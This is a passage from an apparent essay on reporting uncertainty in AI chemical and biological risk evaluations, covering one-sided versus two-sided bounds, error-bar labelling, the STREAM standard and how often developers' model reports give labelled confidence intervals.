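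Suppose a model scores 45% on 322 items and the threshold is 50%. The standard error is 2.77 points, so the usual two-sided 95% interval extends up to 50.4% and the developer can't rule out the capability.

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For a rule-out, the only error that matters is a true accuracy above the upper bound. A one-sided 95% bound allows the full 5% at that end, so it is 1.645 standard errors above the score instead of 1.96. This lowers the bound to 49.6%, and the developer can rule the capability out.

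Both calculations are correct, but they carry different risks of error. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 50%, the one-sided rule would wrongly clear it about 5% of the time and the two-sided rule about 2.5%. Reporting "95%" without saying whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided hides this difference.

The table gives the score a model must stay below to rule out a true accuracy of 50%, using the Wilson method.

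| Test | Items | One-sided 95% bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 35.7% | 32.9% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | 108 | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| VCT, original | 322 | 45.4% | 44.5% |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 47.7% | 47.3% |

Short tests make it hard to clear a model that is only slightly below the threshold. With 322 items and the one-sided rule, a model with a true accuracy of 45% would be cleared a little over half the time.

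If the threshold comes from an expert average, the developer also has to decide whether to treat it as exact. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the model's upper bound of 52.5% is almost 10 points below a fixed threshold of 62%, but the experts' true average could be as low as 51.7%. The fixed threshold is fine as a decision rule, but an upper bound almost 10 points below it doesn't show that the model is that much worse than experts.

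### Which error costs more

A developer can mistakenly clear a model that has the dangerous capability and release it with weak safeguards, or mistakenly restrict a model that lacks it, which costs money and makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers. The first mistake is usually worse when the capability could contribute to a catastrophic weapon, and it may be irreversible if the developer publishes the model's weights.

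The conclusion can depend on whether a developer has to show that a model is above the threshold or below it. Suppose a model gets 20 of 33 questions right, or 61%, and the threshold is 50%. The developer could truthfully write that the model "did not significantly exceed" the threshold, because that would take a score above 64% on 33 questions, even though the best estimate is well above the threshold. If the developer instead has to show that the model is below the threshold, a short test makes that harder.

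According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic activated stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the risk, even though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. They consider the decision largely justified. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic also added protections for the higher CB-2 threshold after concluding that its model did not reach it, and proposes defined warning levels for such cases. A confidence interval that contains the threshold would be a reasonable trigger for such a warning.

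The confidence level should also reflect the consequences of a wrong decision, because the 5% convention has no particular justification for decisions about weapons. With a one-sided 99% bound, the model that scored 45% on 322 items has an upper bound of 51.4% and again fails the rule-out.

The threshold can be set too high. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that some companies' thresholds are approaching a level at which virologists, who have enough skill to cause serious harm, would count as "not concerning enough". Showing that a model falls below such a threshold is little evidence that it is safe, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

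### Fixing the rule before the test

A developer who sees the 45% score before choosing a method can use the one-sided bound and announce a rule-out, or use the two-sided interval and call the result inconclusive. Choosing the threshold, the answer format or the treatment of refusals after seeing the score gives the developer more control over the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend setting thresholds before testing, ideally on record with a credible third party.

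In one of their invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is weak evidence for it and requires more testing. Treating low and high scores differently makes sense for an easy test, but the 60% threshold should apply to the upper confidence bound rather than the score. On a 100-item test, a score of 58% would count as strong evidence against expert-level ability under the current rule, even though its one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 66%.

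The rule also needs to specify how to combine the results of several tests. If a developer clears a model only when every test rules out the capability, the chance of clearing a model that is at or above any of the thresholds is at most 5%. If it is enough for one test to rule out the capability, that chance grows with each added test.

The main objection is that risk decisions draw on many kinds of evidence, and a rigid rule could force a bad decision when something unexpected turns up. Reed and colleagues accept that overall judgements are harder to register in advance. They suggest that the developer publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, and revise it later if needed. Readers could then see any changes and ask why they were made.

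## Labelling the interval so that readers can use it

In the earlier example, a model averaged 60% over ten runs of a 322-item virology test. Its developer could correctly report this result as "60% ± 0.5", "60% ± 2.3" or "60% ± 5.9", depending on what "±" means. Without a label, readers have to guess which meaning the developer chose.

### What an unlabelled bar can mean

For this one result, the number after "±", or the length of an error bar on either side of the score, could be any of the ten quantities in the table, all in percentage points. The first column treats the items as fixed, and the second treats them as a sample of similar questions.

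| Meaning of "±" | Runs only | Items and runs |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 1.6 | 41 |
| One standard error | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% interval | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 95% interval | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 99% interval | 1.3 | 5.9 |

Readers would probably see that 41 points is not a margin of error, but any of the other figures could plausibly be one, and the largest of those is about 12 times the smallest.

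The two standard deviations describe how much single runs and single items vary, whereas a standard error describes how precise an average is. Habibzadeh (2025) explains this distinction for medical writers in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*. After 100 runs, the standard deviation between runs would still be about 1.6 points, but the standard error over runs would fall to 0.16.

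Even when a bar is labelled "standard error", its confidence level depends on the number of observations. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, a range of one standard error either side of an average is a 68% interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. A developer who calculates the standard error from the total scores of three runs has three observations, so a 95% interval for variation between runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the score, compared with 1.96 in a large sample.

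Readers tend to assume that an unlabelled error bar shows whatever is usual in their own field. In the journals reviewed in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, 85.6% of papers had at least one bar graph, and most of those papers used error bars of one standard error. People who follow opinion polls are used to 95% margins. Two such readers could look at the same error bar and disagree by a factor of two about how uncertain the score is. Many readers don't notice that the label is missing. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed when the type of error bar was unstated.

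Visualisation specialists leave out the label too. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) checked 163 papers from four years of a leading information visualisation conference. Of the 46 papers that plotted averages, 36 used error bars, and 22 of those didn't label them. The labelled bars showed six different things, including standard deviations, standard errors, 80% intervals and 95% intervals.

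### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Suppose two models answer 322 items once each and score 52% and 58%. If the error bars show one standard error, they run from 49.2% to 54.8% for the first model and from 55.2% to 60.8% for the second. The bars don't touch, so the second model looks clearly better. If the bars show 95% intervals for the same data, they run from 46.5% to 57.5% and from 52.6% to 63.4%, so they overlap by about 5 points.

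*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) opens with a chart of this kind, in which GPT-5.5 seems to win until the error bars are doubled. Arawjo argues that people treat an error bar as nearly certain to contain the true value, but a bar of one standard error contains it only about 68% of the time. Arawjo wants developers to plot 95% intervals by default, label every bar, and still report standard errors in the text or a table.

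Most of the AI error bars that Arawjo had recently seen were standard errors, often with unclear labels:

- The data company Scale AI published averages with an unexplained "±", which its full leaderboard called only a "range".
- The research group Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors, but only in two views of an interactive chart.
- Anthropic wrote "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't say whether the bars are standard errors or intervals, or at what level.
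- The evaluation organisation METR was the one good case. It used 95% intervals and labelled them, although the bars were so faint that readers could easily miss them.

Anthropic's label includes the phrase "within problems". If this means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed, the bars cover only variation between runs. Relabelling them as 95% intervals would then specify the confidence level, but the bars would still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

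The case for 95% intervals is clearest when a reader compares one score with a fixed threshold. A score of 54% on 322 items has a one-standard-error bar from 51.2% to 56.8%, which seems to rule out a true accuracy of 50%. The 95% interval runs from 48.6% to 59.4%, which includes 50%.

The argument that one-standard-error bars are misleading is weaker when two models are compared on the same test. These bars stop overlapping when the gap between the models exceeds two standard errors. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison becomes significant when the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, so checking for overlap gives about the right answer. That agreement is a coincidence, because with no correlation, bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of 0.16. Neither kind of bar can replace an interval for the difference between the models.

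I think Arawjo is right about the default, but labelling the error bar matters more than choosing between a standard error and a 95% interval, because readers can't convert an unlabelled bar. If the bar is labelled, readers can convert between the two on a test of a few hundred items with a score near the middle. That conversion fails on a very short test or with a score near 100%, so the developer should publish both ends of a Wilson interval in those cases.

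### How people misread error bars

Researchers who use error bars in their own work also misread them. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) reports an online study of 473 researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience or medicine. They saw two averages with error bars and moved one average until they judged the two to be just significantly different at the 5% level.

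Suppose two independent averages come from large samples and have equal standard errors. Their difference has a p-value of about 0.05 when bars of one standard error have a gap between them of about 0.8 standard errors, or when 95% intervals overlap by a little over a quarter of their length. Belia and colleagues found that many respondents had severe misconceptions about this and didn't adequately distinguish the two types of bar. Many also didn't appreciate that it matters whether the averages are independent. AI evaluators make the same mistake when they ignore that two models answered the same items. Correll and Gleicher describe the experts' implied p-values as wrong by orders of magnitude.

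Correll and Gleicher then tested the general public. They recruited 240 people online for three experiments and showed each person 36 charts of invented polls, weather forecasts or financial predictions.

In the first experiment, 96 people saw an average with a 95% interval and a red dot marking a possible outcome. They guessed whether the real result would be above or below the dot, and rated how likely that outcome was. On ordinary bar charts, they rated dots inside the coloured bar as more likely than those the same distance above the average. The error bar extends equally in both directions, so the colour should not have affected their ratings. On charts symmetrical around the average, this bias wasn't significant.

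In the second experiment, all 48 participants could read the margin of error in text below a bar chart, but only half also saw it drawn as error bars. The sensible guess was that the real result would fall on the same side of the possible outcome as the average. People who saw error bars guessed this way in 91.6% of trials, compared with 62.2% for people who had only the text. The text-only group was also more confident, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.9. A developer who plots model scores without error bars and puts the margin of error in a footnote may therefore leave readers less accurate and more confident.

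In the third experiment, 96 people compared two averages and predicted a winner. They chose the leader 95.4% of the time whichever chart they saw. Their confidence rose gradually as the evidence got stronger, which is encouraging, but it was higher with bar charts. For gaps that weren't statistically significant, it averaged 4.42 with bar charts and 4.15 with the other charts. The difference is small, and nobody in these experiments had anything at stake.

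### What gradient plots add

Correll and Gleicher tested the gradient plot as one alternative. It shows the 95% interval as a solid block of colour that fades out beyond both ends, so no sharp line separates values that seem possible from those that don't. A violin plot has a similar effect but uses width, tapering on both sides of the average.

Sharp lines encourage the cliff effect, in which confidence drops suddenly when a p-value crosses 0.05. Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, measured this effect in 113 researchers who used statistics. Participants saw results from an invented drug trial and rated, from 0 to 1, how confident they were that the drug had an effect. When the p-value went from 0.04 to 0.06, which is almost no change in the evidence, average confidence fell by 0.29 with ordinary interval bars and by 0.15 with gradient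 and violin plots. With text that gave the interval and the p-value, the drop was between those two values. The drop was largest among experts in statistics and machine learning, who are also likely readers of model reports.

That experiment compared one average with zero, which resembles comparing a model with a fixed threshold. In a second experiment, 37 researchers compared a treatment group with a control group, which is more like comparing two models. Helske and colleagues found no clear cliff effect and little difference between the charts. The sample was too small to show that chart design doesn't matter when comparing two models, but the evidence for gradient plots is stronger for comparisons with a threshold.

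Arawjo proposes a smudge plot for AI results. It is solid across the 95% interval, fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and nearly disappears at the ends of the 99.9% interval. The developer calculates all three intervals with the same method, so the plot doesn't depend on a bell curve. For a score of 58% on 322 items, the solid part would run from about 53% to 63%, the 99% interval from 51% to 65% and the 99.9% interval from 49% to 67%. A reader could see that a true accuracy of 50% is unlikely but not impossible, whereas an ordinary 95% error bar would show only that 50% is outside the interval.

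A gradient plot still needs a label, because readers can't tell from the shading whether the uncertainty includes variation between benchmark items or only between runs. Some of Helske and colleagues' participants also said that readers could mistake a violin plot of uncertainty for the usual kind, which shows the spread of the data.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for describing a chemical or biological benchmark result. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Only information in the model report counts, so an interval that appears only in a separate paper gets no credit.

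Under criterion 4.ii, a report earns half a point if it gives a suitable measure of uncertainty with the score, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its level stated. To earn the full point, the report must also state the number of runs. It must give the uncertainty in text, in a table or on a graph with clear text labels, so readers don't have to estimate it from the length of a bar. Other criteria cover the number of items and the uncertainty of a human baseline.

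These requirements would fix most of the labels that Arawjo criticises, but criterion 4.ii doesn't require developers to say whether the interval covers items, runs or both. Its example answer is the invented score from the previous section, 47.3% over 10 full runs with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and readers can't tell which of these the interval covers. If the interval covers items as well as runs, a half-width of 5.2 points would be about right for a test of 250 to 350 right-or-wrong questions, depending on how much the answers vary between runs.

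The standard deviation in a neighbouring example suggests that the interval covers only variation between runs. But another example in the standard gives the same score and interval for five runs, and five runs with that standard deviation would produce a half-width of about 7 points. The mismatch does no harm because the examples are only illustrations, but it shows how hard it is to work out what an interval means from the numbers around it.

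The developer in the opening example could write "60%, standard error 0.5 points, 10 runs" and earn full credit. A reader could then multiply the standard error by 1.96 and conclude that the model's virology ability is known to within a point, when the correct margin for that claim is 4.5 points. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of measure to evaluators, and wanted to avoid adding much work for safety teams. A future version could require evaluators to name the source of variation, since this takes only a few more words.

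### Other reporting rules and which ones are binding

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS is stricter on this point. In 2019 it introduced a reproducibility checklist, which McCaslin and colleagues call perhaps the most successful standard of its kind. NeurIPS asks authors in its paper checklist to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. Authors must submit the checklist with their paper, but they can answer "no" to a question and explain why. The requirement applies to conference papers, not to developers' model reports.

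Government guidance is more general. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The paper asks for "appropriate uncertainty quantification" and gives standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals as examples. It also tells evaluators to run several trials per item and document how many, but doesn't ask them to state the confidence level or the source of variation.

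The network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's guidance on automated benchmark tests, which also covers what evaluators should disclose. Both documents are voluntary.

A more specific post from the same network, AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appears on a Canadian government website. It proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson method. The post explains that the interval concerns performance on similar questions, so readers know that it reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions. But it then describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with different questions, which is not quite what a 95% interval means, as explained earlier.

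The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule. According to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are sound for the conditions tested, and external validity means they carry over to real use. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. A labelled interval would help support a claim of validity, but a requirement to demonstrate validity is much looser than a rule to publish a labelled interval.

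STREAM is also voluntary, so none of these documents gives developers in general a specific, binding duty to publish a fully labelled interval with a biology or chemistry score.

### Writing a full label

Experimental biologists have had clear rules for error bars since 2007, when Cumming, Fidler and Vaux published *Error bars in experimental biology*. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *On the use of Error bars* lists these rules. The first two are to say what the bars represent and to state the number of experiments. The third is to use bars only for independently repeated experiments, not for replicates, which are repeat measurements of the same sample. Ten runs on the same 322 items are replicates when the claim is about virology in general.

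A full label for the opening example could read:

> The model answered 60.0% of items on the virology test correctly (95% confidence interval 55.5% to 64.4%). The score comes from 10 runs of 322 items. The interval accounts for the choice of items and the variation between runs. It is a Wilson interval, with the sample size adjusted for repeated runs.

A reader who knows the kind of interval and its level can convert the interval to a standard error and compare it with other results. The item count shows whether the developer used the whole test or a subset. The source of variation determines which claims the interval can support, and the method lets a reader check the calculation. On a crowded chart, a shorter label is enough: "Bars: 95% confidence intervals over items and runs; 322 items, 10 runs; adjusted Wilson method."

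Compare a poor label for the same result: "60% ± 0.5 (10 runs)". It gives no level, no item count and no source of variation. The right correction depends on the claim. If the developer wants to show that a software update didn't change the score on this test, the label could be:

> The model answered 60.0% of these 322 items correctly over 10 runs (95% confidence interval 59.0% to 61.0%). The interval covers only variation between runs, estimated from the results on each item.

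If the developer wants to say how much virology the model knows, that interval is too narrow, even if it is clearly labelled. The first label is the right one for that purpose. The "± 0.3%" that SecureBio published for a version of GPT-5.5 needs the same kind of correction.

Before publishing a score, a developer can check that the report does the following:

1. Name the kind of interval and its confidence level, and say if it is one-sided.
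2. Give the number of items the model answered, and the number of groups if items share a passage, image or template.
3. Give the number of runs.
4. Say whether the interval covers items, runs or both.
5. Name the method.
6. Draw the interval on any chart of the scores, with the label next to it.
7. For a claim that two scores differ, give a labelled interval for the difference and say whether the comparison is paired.

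## How often developers report labelled intervals

The most direct evidence is three model reports published in spring 2025, only one of which gave labelled intervals with its VCT scores. Some later reports do better, but the reporting rate depends heavily on whether one counts developers, tests or complete labels.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues graded three reports against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). All three predate the standard, so the developers could not have written them to fit it.

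For most tests, two analysts separately assessed every criterion that applied. For each one, they noted the relevant details in the report, judged the criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote a short reason. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they still disagreed. Only one analyst did the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time, but all three researchers discussed the result.

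Reed and colleagues sent the grades to each company's safety team and invited objections before finalising them. Companies had an obvious reason to point out any interval the graders had missed, so a simple oversight is less likely. The researchers still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of the grades.

All three reports included some version of VCT. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the human experts' score, which Anthropic and OpenAI included.

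The Gemini report also met the fewest criteria of the three. On its best-described tests, it at least partly met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and OpenAI met 11 of 20 on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. A labelled interval therefore does not reliably indicate how well a developer has described the rest of a test.

Reed and colleagues found no labelled interval with o3's VCT score of 59%, although OpenAI's report mentions 95% intervals in a general note on method. Readers can't tell from that note how far off the score could be.

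One report in three is a rate of 33%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 6% to 79%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Reed and colleagues chose reports on frontier models from companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and took only one report per company. They excluded companies that had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about these tests to grade. The companies in their sample were among the most transparent, so the rate across all developers was probably lower.

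How much lower the rate is depends on whether it includes developers that publish no such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers in mid-2025 and listed no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1. Counting DeepSeek as a developer without labelled intervals lowers the rate, but if it is excluded, the rate describes only how carefully developers report the tests they choose to publish. A developer that omits intervals could then raise the industry's rate by publishing no tests.

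### Reports from 2026

The table adds three later reports to the three from 2025. It leaves out the 2026 reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers, so it shows a range of practice but not how often developers across the industry report labelled intervals.

| Model report | Test | What accompanies the score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | VCT, single-select | No labelled interval |
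| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | VCT, multiple-response | No labelled interval |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | VCT, single-select | Labelled confidence interval |
| Meta Code World Model, 2026 | WMDP, biology and chemistry | 95% bootstrap interval and number of items |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | VCT | No interval in the text or caption (pages 17–18) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | VCT | 95% bootstrap interval, without items, number of runs or source of variation (page 24) |
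| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Long-form virology tasks | No interval in the text or caption (pages 22–23) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | RNA sequence design | Eight runs shown as points, no interval (page 28) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Viral capsid prediction | Box plot of eight runs per condition, no interval (page 31) |

Meta's intervals are the most useful for judging a model's ability. Their widths almost exactly match those given by the basic formula, so they must account for the choice of benchmark questions.

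The VCT chart caption in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the scores as averages across all trials with a "bootstrap 95% CI". This label gives the kind of interval, the confidence level and part of the method, which is more than Anthropic gave for Opus 4. But the caption omits the number of trials, the number of items in each, and whether the bootstrap resampled items or trials. Under STREAM, the label would earn at most half a point for uncertainty because the number of runs is missing.

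In the earlier ten-run example, allowing for the choice of items widened the margin from 1.0 point to 4.5 points. A reader could therefore measure the error bars on the chart and guess whether they include this uncertainty. Bars that extend only about a point would have to leave it out, unless the test had thousands of items.

Anthropic labels an interval better in the same document's section on automated AI research, where it gives the model's score on a general index of capabilities as 161.98. Unlike the virology score, this score has a bracket stating the 95% interval, from 158.20 to 169.00, and the sample size of 46.

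Two months earlier, in its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had called the model's VCT score of 0.59 an improvement over Mythos 5's 0.56, without giving an interval in the text or caption. The 3-point gap is well within the usual margin for such a comparison, and Anthropic itself dismissed differences of this size after its software update. With an interval, readers could have reached that conclusion in July. The mistake had little effect on the risk decision, because Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in biology.

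For the July report, Anthropic tested several snapshots (versions of the model saved during training) and reported the highest score on each test. It did this to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do, which is a sensible precaution, but the highest of several scores tends to be too high by chance. If three snapshots were equally good and each run varied by 1.6 points, as in the 322-item example, the highest of three single runs would on average be about 1.4 points too high. An ordinary interval around that score would also be centred too high. Developers should therefore label such a score as a maximum and give the number of snapshots.

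An interval would have been most useful for the long-form virology tasks. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of them, and Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.81. The threshold would fall inside the interval if the margin of error were larger than 0.002 for Opus 5 or 0.01 for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1's VCT score does have an interval, but it matters much less there because the score is far from that test's threshold.

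### How newer tests change the count

Multiple-choice tests have become a smaller part of these reports. In 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4 on VCT, four subsets of LAB-Bench and a private set of 33 knowledge questions, along with several longer tasks. By September 2026, VCT was the only multiple-choice test among Anthropic's chemical and biological risk evaluations.

OpenAI has changed formats too. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists eight biological and chemical tests. They include an open-ended ProtocolQA and a multi-select virology test, which replaces the single-select version on which o1 and o3 tied. In others, the model predicts laboratory results, such as how a protein will function. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biological tests by the capability level they help to assess, and puts some in a separate group of "additional informational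 assessments".

A published rate of labelled intervals means little unless readers know which evaluations were counted and what qualified as a label. Anthropic ran five automated evaluations of biological risk on Mythos 5.1, and the caption to the results identifies a 95% interval for two of them, VCT and a test of DNA-synthesis screening. The rate is therefore one out of one for multiple-choice tests, two out of five for all the automated evaluations, and zero out of five if only full labels count.

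Some newer tests come with information nearly as good as an interval. For the RNA design task, Anthropic plotted each of the eight runs as a point and marked the average. A reader can estimate the standard deviation of the eight points and multiply it by 0.84 (2.36, the multiplier for eight observations, divided by the square root of 8) to get a 95% half-width for the average. This half-width covers only variation between runs, since every run used the same data. But the reader knows how many runs there were and what the points represent, which isn't true of the VCT interval.

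The human baseline in that comparison is also uncertain. Anthropic treats a model's performance as notable if its average exceeds the 75th percentile of 57 people who did the same task. If those 57 people represent a wider group of specialists, the group's true 75th percentile could lie anywhere between roughly the 36th and 49th lowest of the 57 scores. Anthropic's higher mark, the top human score, is even less stable because it would probably rise if more people took part.

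Intervals can be harder to label for small open-ended tests than for multiple-choice ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test built from 21 unpublished experimental results that seven academics supplied. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply directly. An evaluator can still give each forecast an error score, average the scores and calculate the standard error from their spread.

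If the forecasts were marked right or wrong, the interval around a score near 50% on 21 items would extend about 20 points on each side. Results from the same academic probably resemble one another, which would widen the interval further, but seven groups are too few to measure that resemblance well. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right for its size.

An interval may add very little in human-run studies. Three chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Anthropic plotted each rating as a separate dot, which was better than reporting an average with a margin of error because that would have hidden the disagreement.

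In another exercise, five small teams each had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with AI help. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model. The Wilson interval for seven out of nine runs from 45% to 94%, so the result is compatible with anything from about half of such people to nearly all. STREAM's current version doesn't cover studies of this kind, so a count based on it would leave them out whether or not they reported intervals.

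### Outside evaluators

Independent testers don't consistently label intervals better than developers do. SecureBio, for example, reported "± 0.3%" for a version of GPT-5.5 without clearly labelling it. SecureBio did state the number of items and runs, which Anthropic did not do for Mythos 5.1.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, summarizes its tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and puts the full results, methods and limitations in a separate technical report. The summary describes the model's biology results as mixed compared with earlier models, "rather than a distinct step change". This arrangement is reasonable for specialists, but a reader of the summary needs the error margins to know whether "mixed" means real gains and losses or scores that moved by chance.

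Other groups vary in how clearly they label their intervals. Among the examples in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, METR labelled its error bars clearly, while Epoch AI labelled them only in part. Keller and colleagues at NIST followed the best practice by reporting separate intervals for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but they were studying statistical methods, not testing a model before release.

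A large audit suggests that outsiders document their tests somewhat more fully than developers do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. It checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature and maximum answer length. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of these details on average, and the developers' contained none.

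The comparison is only indirect evidence about intervals, because those settings don't measure uncertainty. The records also come from automatic converters, leaderboards and volunteers, so the database could be missing settings that a developer published in a long PDF.

### Wider counts

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, and only 16% of the papers, or about 71, used any statistical tests, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. This is the most quoted figure on statistical practice.

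The 16% is good evidence that statistical analysis is uncommon in the field that produces these benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how often developers report labelled intervals for their biology scores. It is sometimes misread as the share of AI results that come with error bars, but a paper could give a labelled interval for every score without running a statistical test, or report a p-value without any interval. The papers also mostly introduce new benchmarks, whereas a model report applies existing ones to a new product.

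The audit by Reuel and colleagues is more recent and much larger, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Among about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for was available.

The audit's basic settings don't include an interval, a standard error or the number of runs, so its 96.5% figure can't be used to work out how often intervals are missing. The audit also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers can seldom estimate the uncertainty by comparing scores from different parties.

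When several organisations reported scores for the same model and benchmark, the scores often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues compared 181 groups of such scores and found differences of more than 5% in 94 of them. They acknowledge that this fixed threshold ignores sampling variation, which is a serious limitation on short tests. If two organisations each ran the same model once on the 108 public ProtocolQA items, and its answers varied as much as in the 322-item example, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five, even with identical settings. Labelled intervals would let readers tell such chance differences from real differences in method.

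Correll and Gleicher checked papers by visualisation researchers and found that they often left out labels too. Those researchers had no product to launch or safety claim to protect, so developers may also have other reasons for leaving intervals out.

### Why developers leave intervals out

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers left out details missing from all three reports, such as example questions, because they either hadn't thought of including them or faced some practical constraint. They don't specifically explain the missing intervals. Time, cost, reluctance to publish a wide margin, and habit could all be reasons, and the evidence for these explanations differs.

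Developers and outside evaluators work under time pressure. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Reports also follow one another quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum and the GPT-6.2 report followed within eleven weeks. Anthropic published reports in July and September, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing the next one by 11 November.

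Short deadlines are a poor explanation for a missing interval, because calculating one takes minutes once the results exist, and labelling it takes even less time. Deadlines can explain why a developer doesn't recruit more experts or add another test. Developers also have room to report intervals. Anthropic spent 16 pages on chemical and biological tests in its Opus 4 report.

The cost of repeated runs is an even weaker explanation. A developer who can't afford repeats can still publish an interval that covers the choice of items, because that requires only a single run. Developers also pay for repeats when they think a test is worth it. For the viral capsid task, Anthropic ran each model eight times in each of five conditions. Each attempt could use up to 24 hours on a high-end chip and two million tokens, for a maximum of 960 hours and 80 million tokens per model. Rerunning a few hundred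 multiple-choice questions should cost far less. Cost matters more in human studies, where each extra data point may require another expert.

Developers can report an interval without revealing their test questions or how they prompt their models. They have good reason to keep some of that secret, and Reed and colleagues accept that example questions could reveal sensitive information and that prompting details could be commercially valuable. The number of items in a private test is hardly sensitive, and Anthropic stated that its weapons-knowledge test had 33 questions.

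A more cynical explanation is that wide intervals weaken the claims developers want to make. A company that says its new model is better than the last one, or no more dangerous, has an incentive not to report that the test is too imprecise to support the claim. Anthropic's description of a 3-point gain on VCT as an improvement fits this explanation.

Other cases don't fit the idea that developers omit intervals to hide inconvenient margins. The long-form virology scores of 0.802 and 0.81 had no interval in the text or caption, but this made the models look more dangerous, because the scores counted as notable. A developer trying to play down the risk would have pointed out that both scores could have landed above 0.80 by chance. Anthropic also volunteered that the small changes in its VCT scores weren't meaningful. These cases suggest that intervals are missing even where omitting them brings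 no advantage, but they are few and come from one company, so they can't rule out that some developers hide inconvenient margins.

I think habit best explains most of the gap. It explains why one score in a document has a complete interval while another has only part of a label, and why academic papers have similar gaps. These tests had no reporting standard in spring 2025, and each company used its own format. Google DeepMind's included intervals but not expert scores, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's did the reverse.

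Habit is also the easiest of these causes to change, although another checklist may not be the way to change it. Reuel and colleagues note that reporting checklists put a heavy burden on evaluators, often duplicate work they have already done, and have not caught on widely. Evaluation software could instead print the items, the runs and a labelled interval next to every score, so that developers would have to remove them deliberately. If intervals were still missing after that, the cynical explanation would be much more plausible.

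## Errors that a confidence interval does not cover

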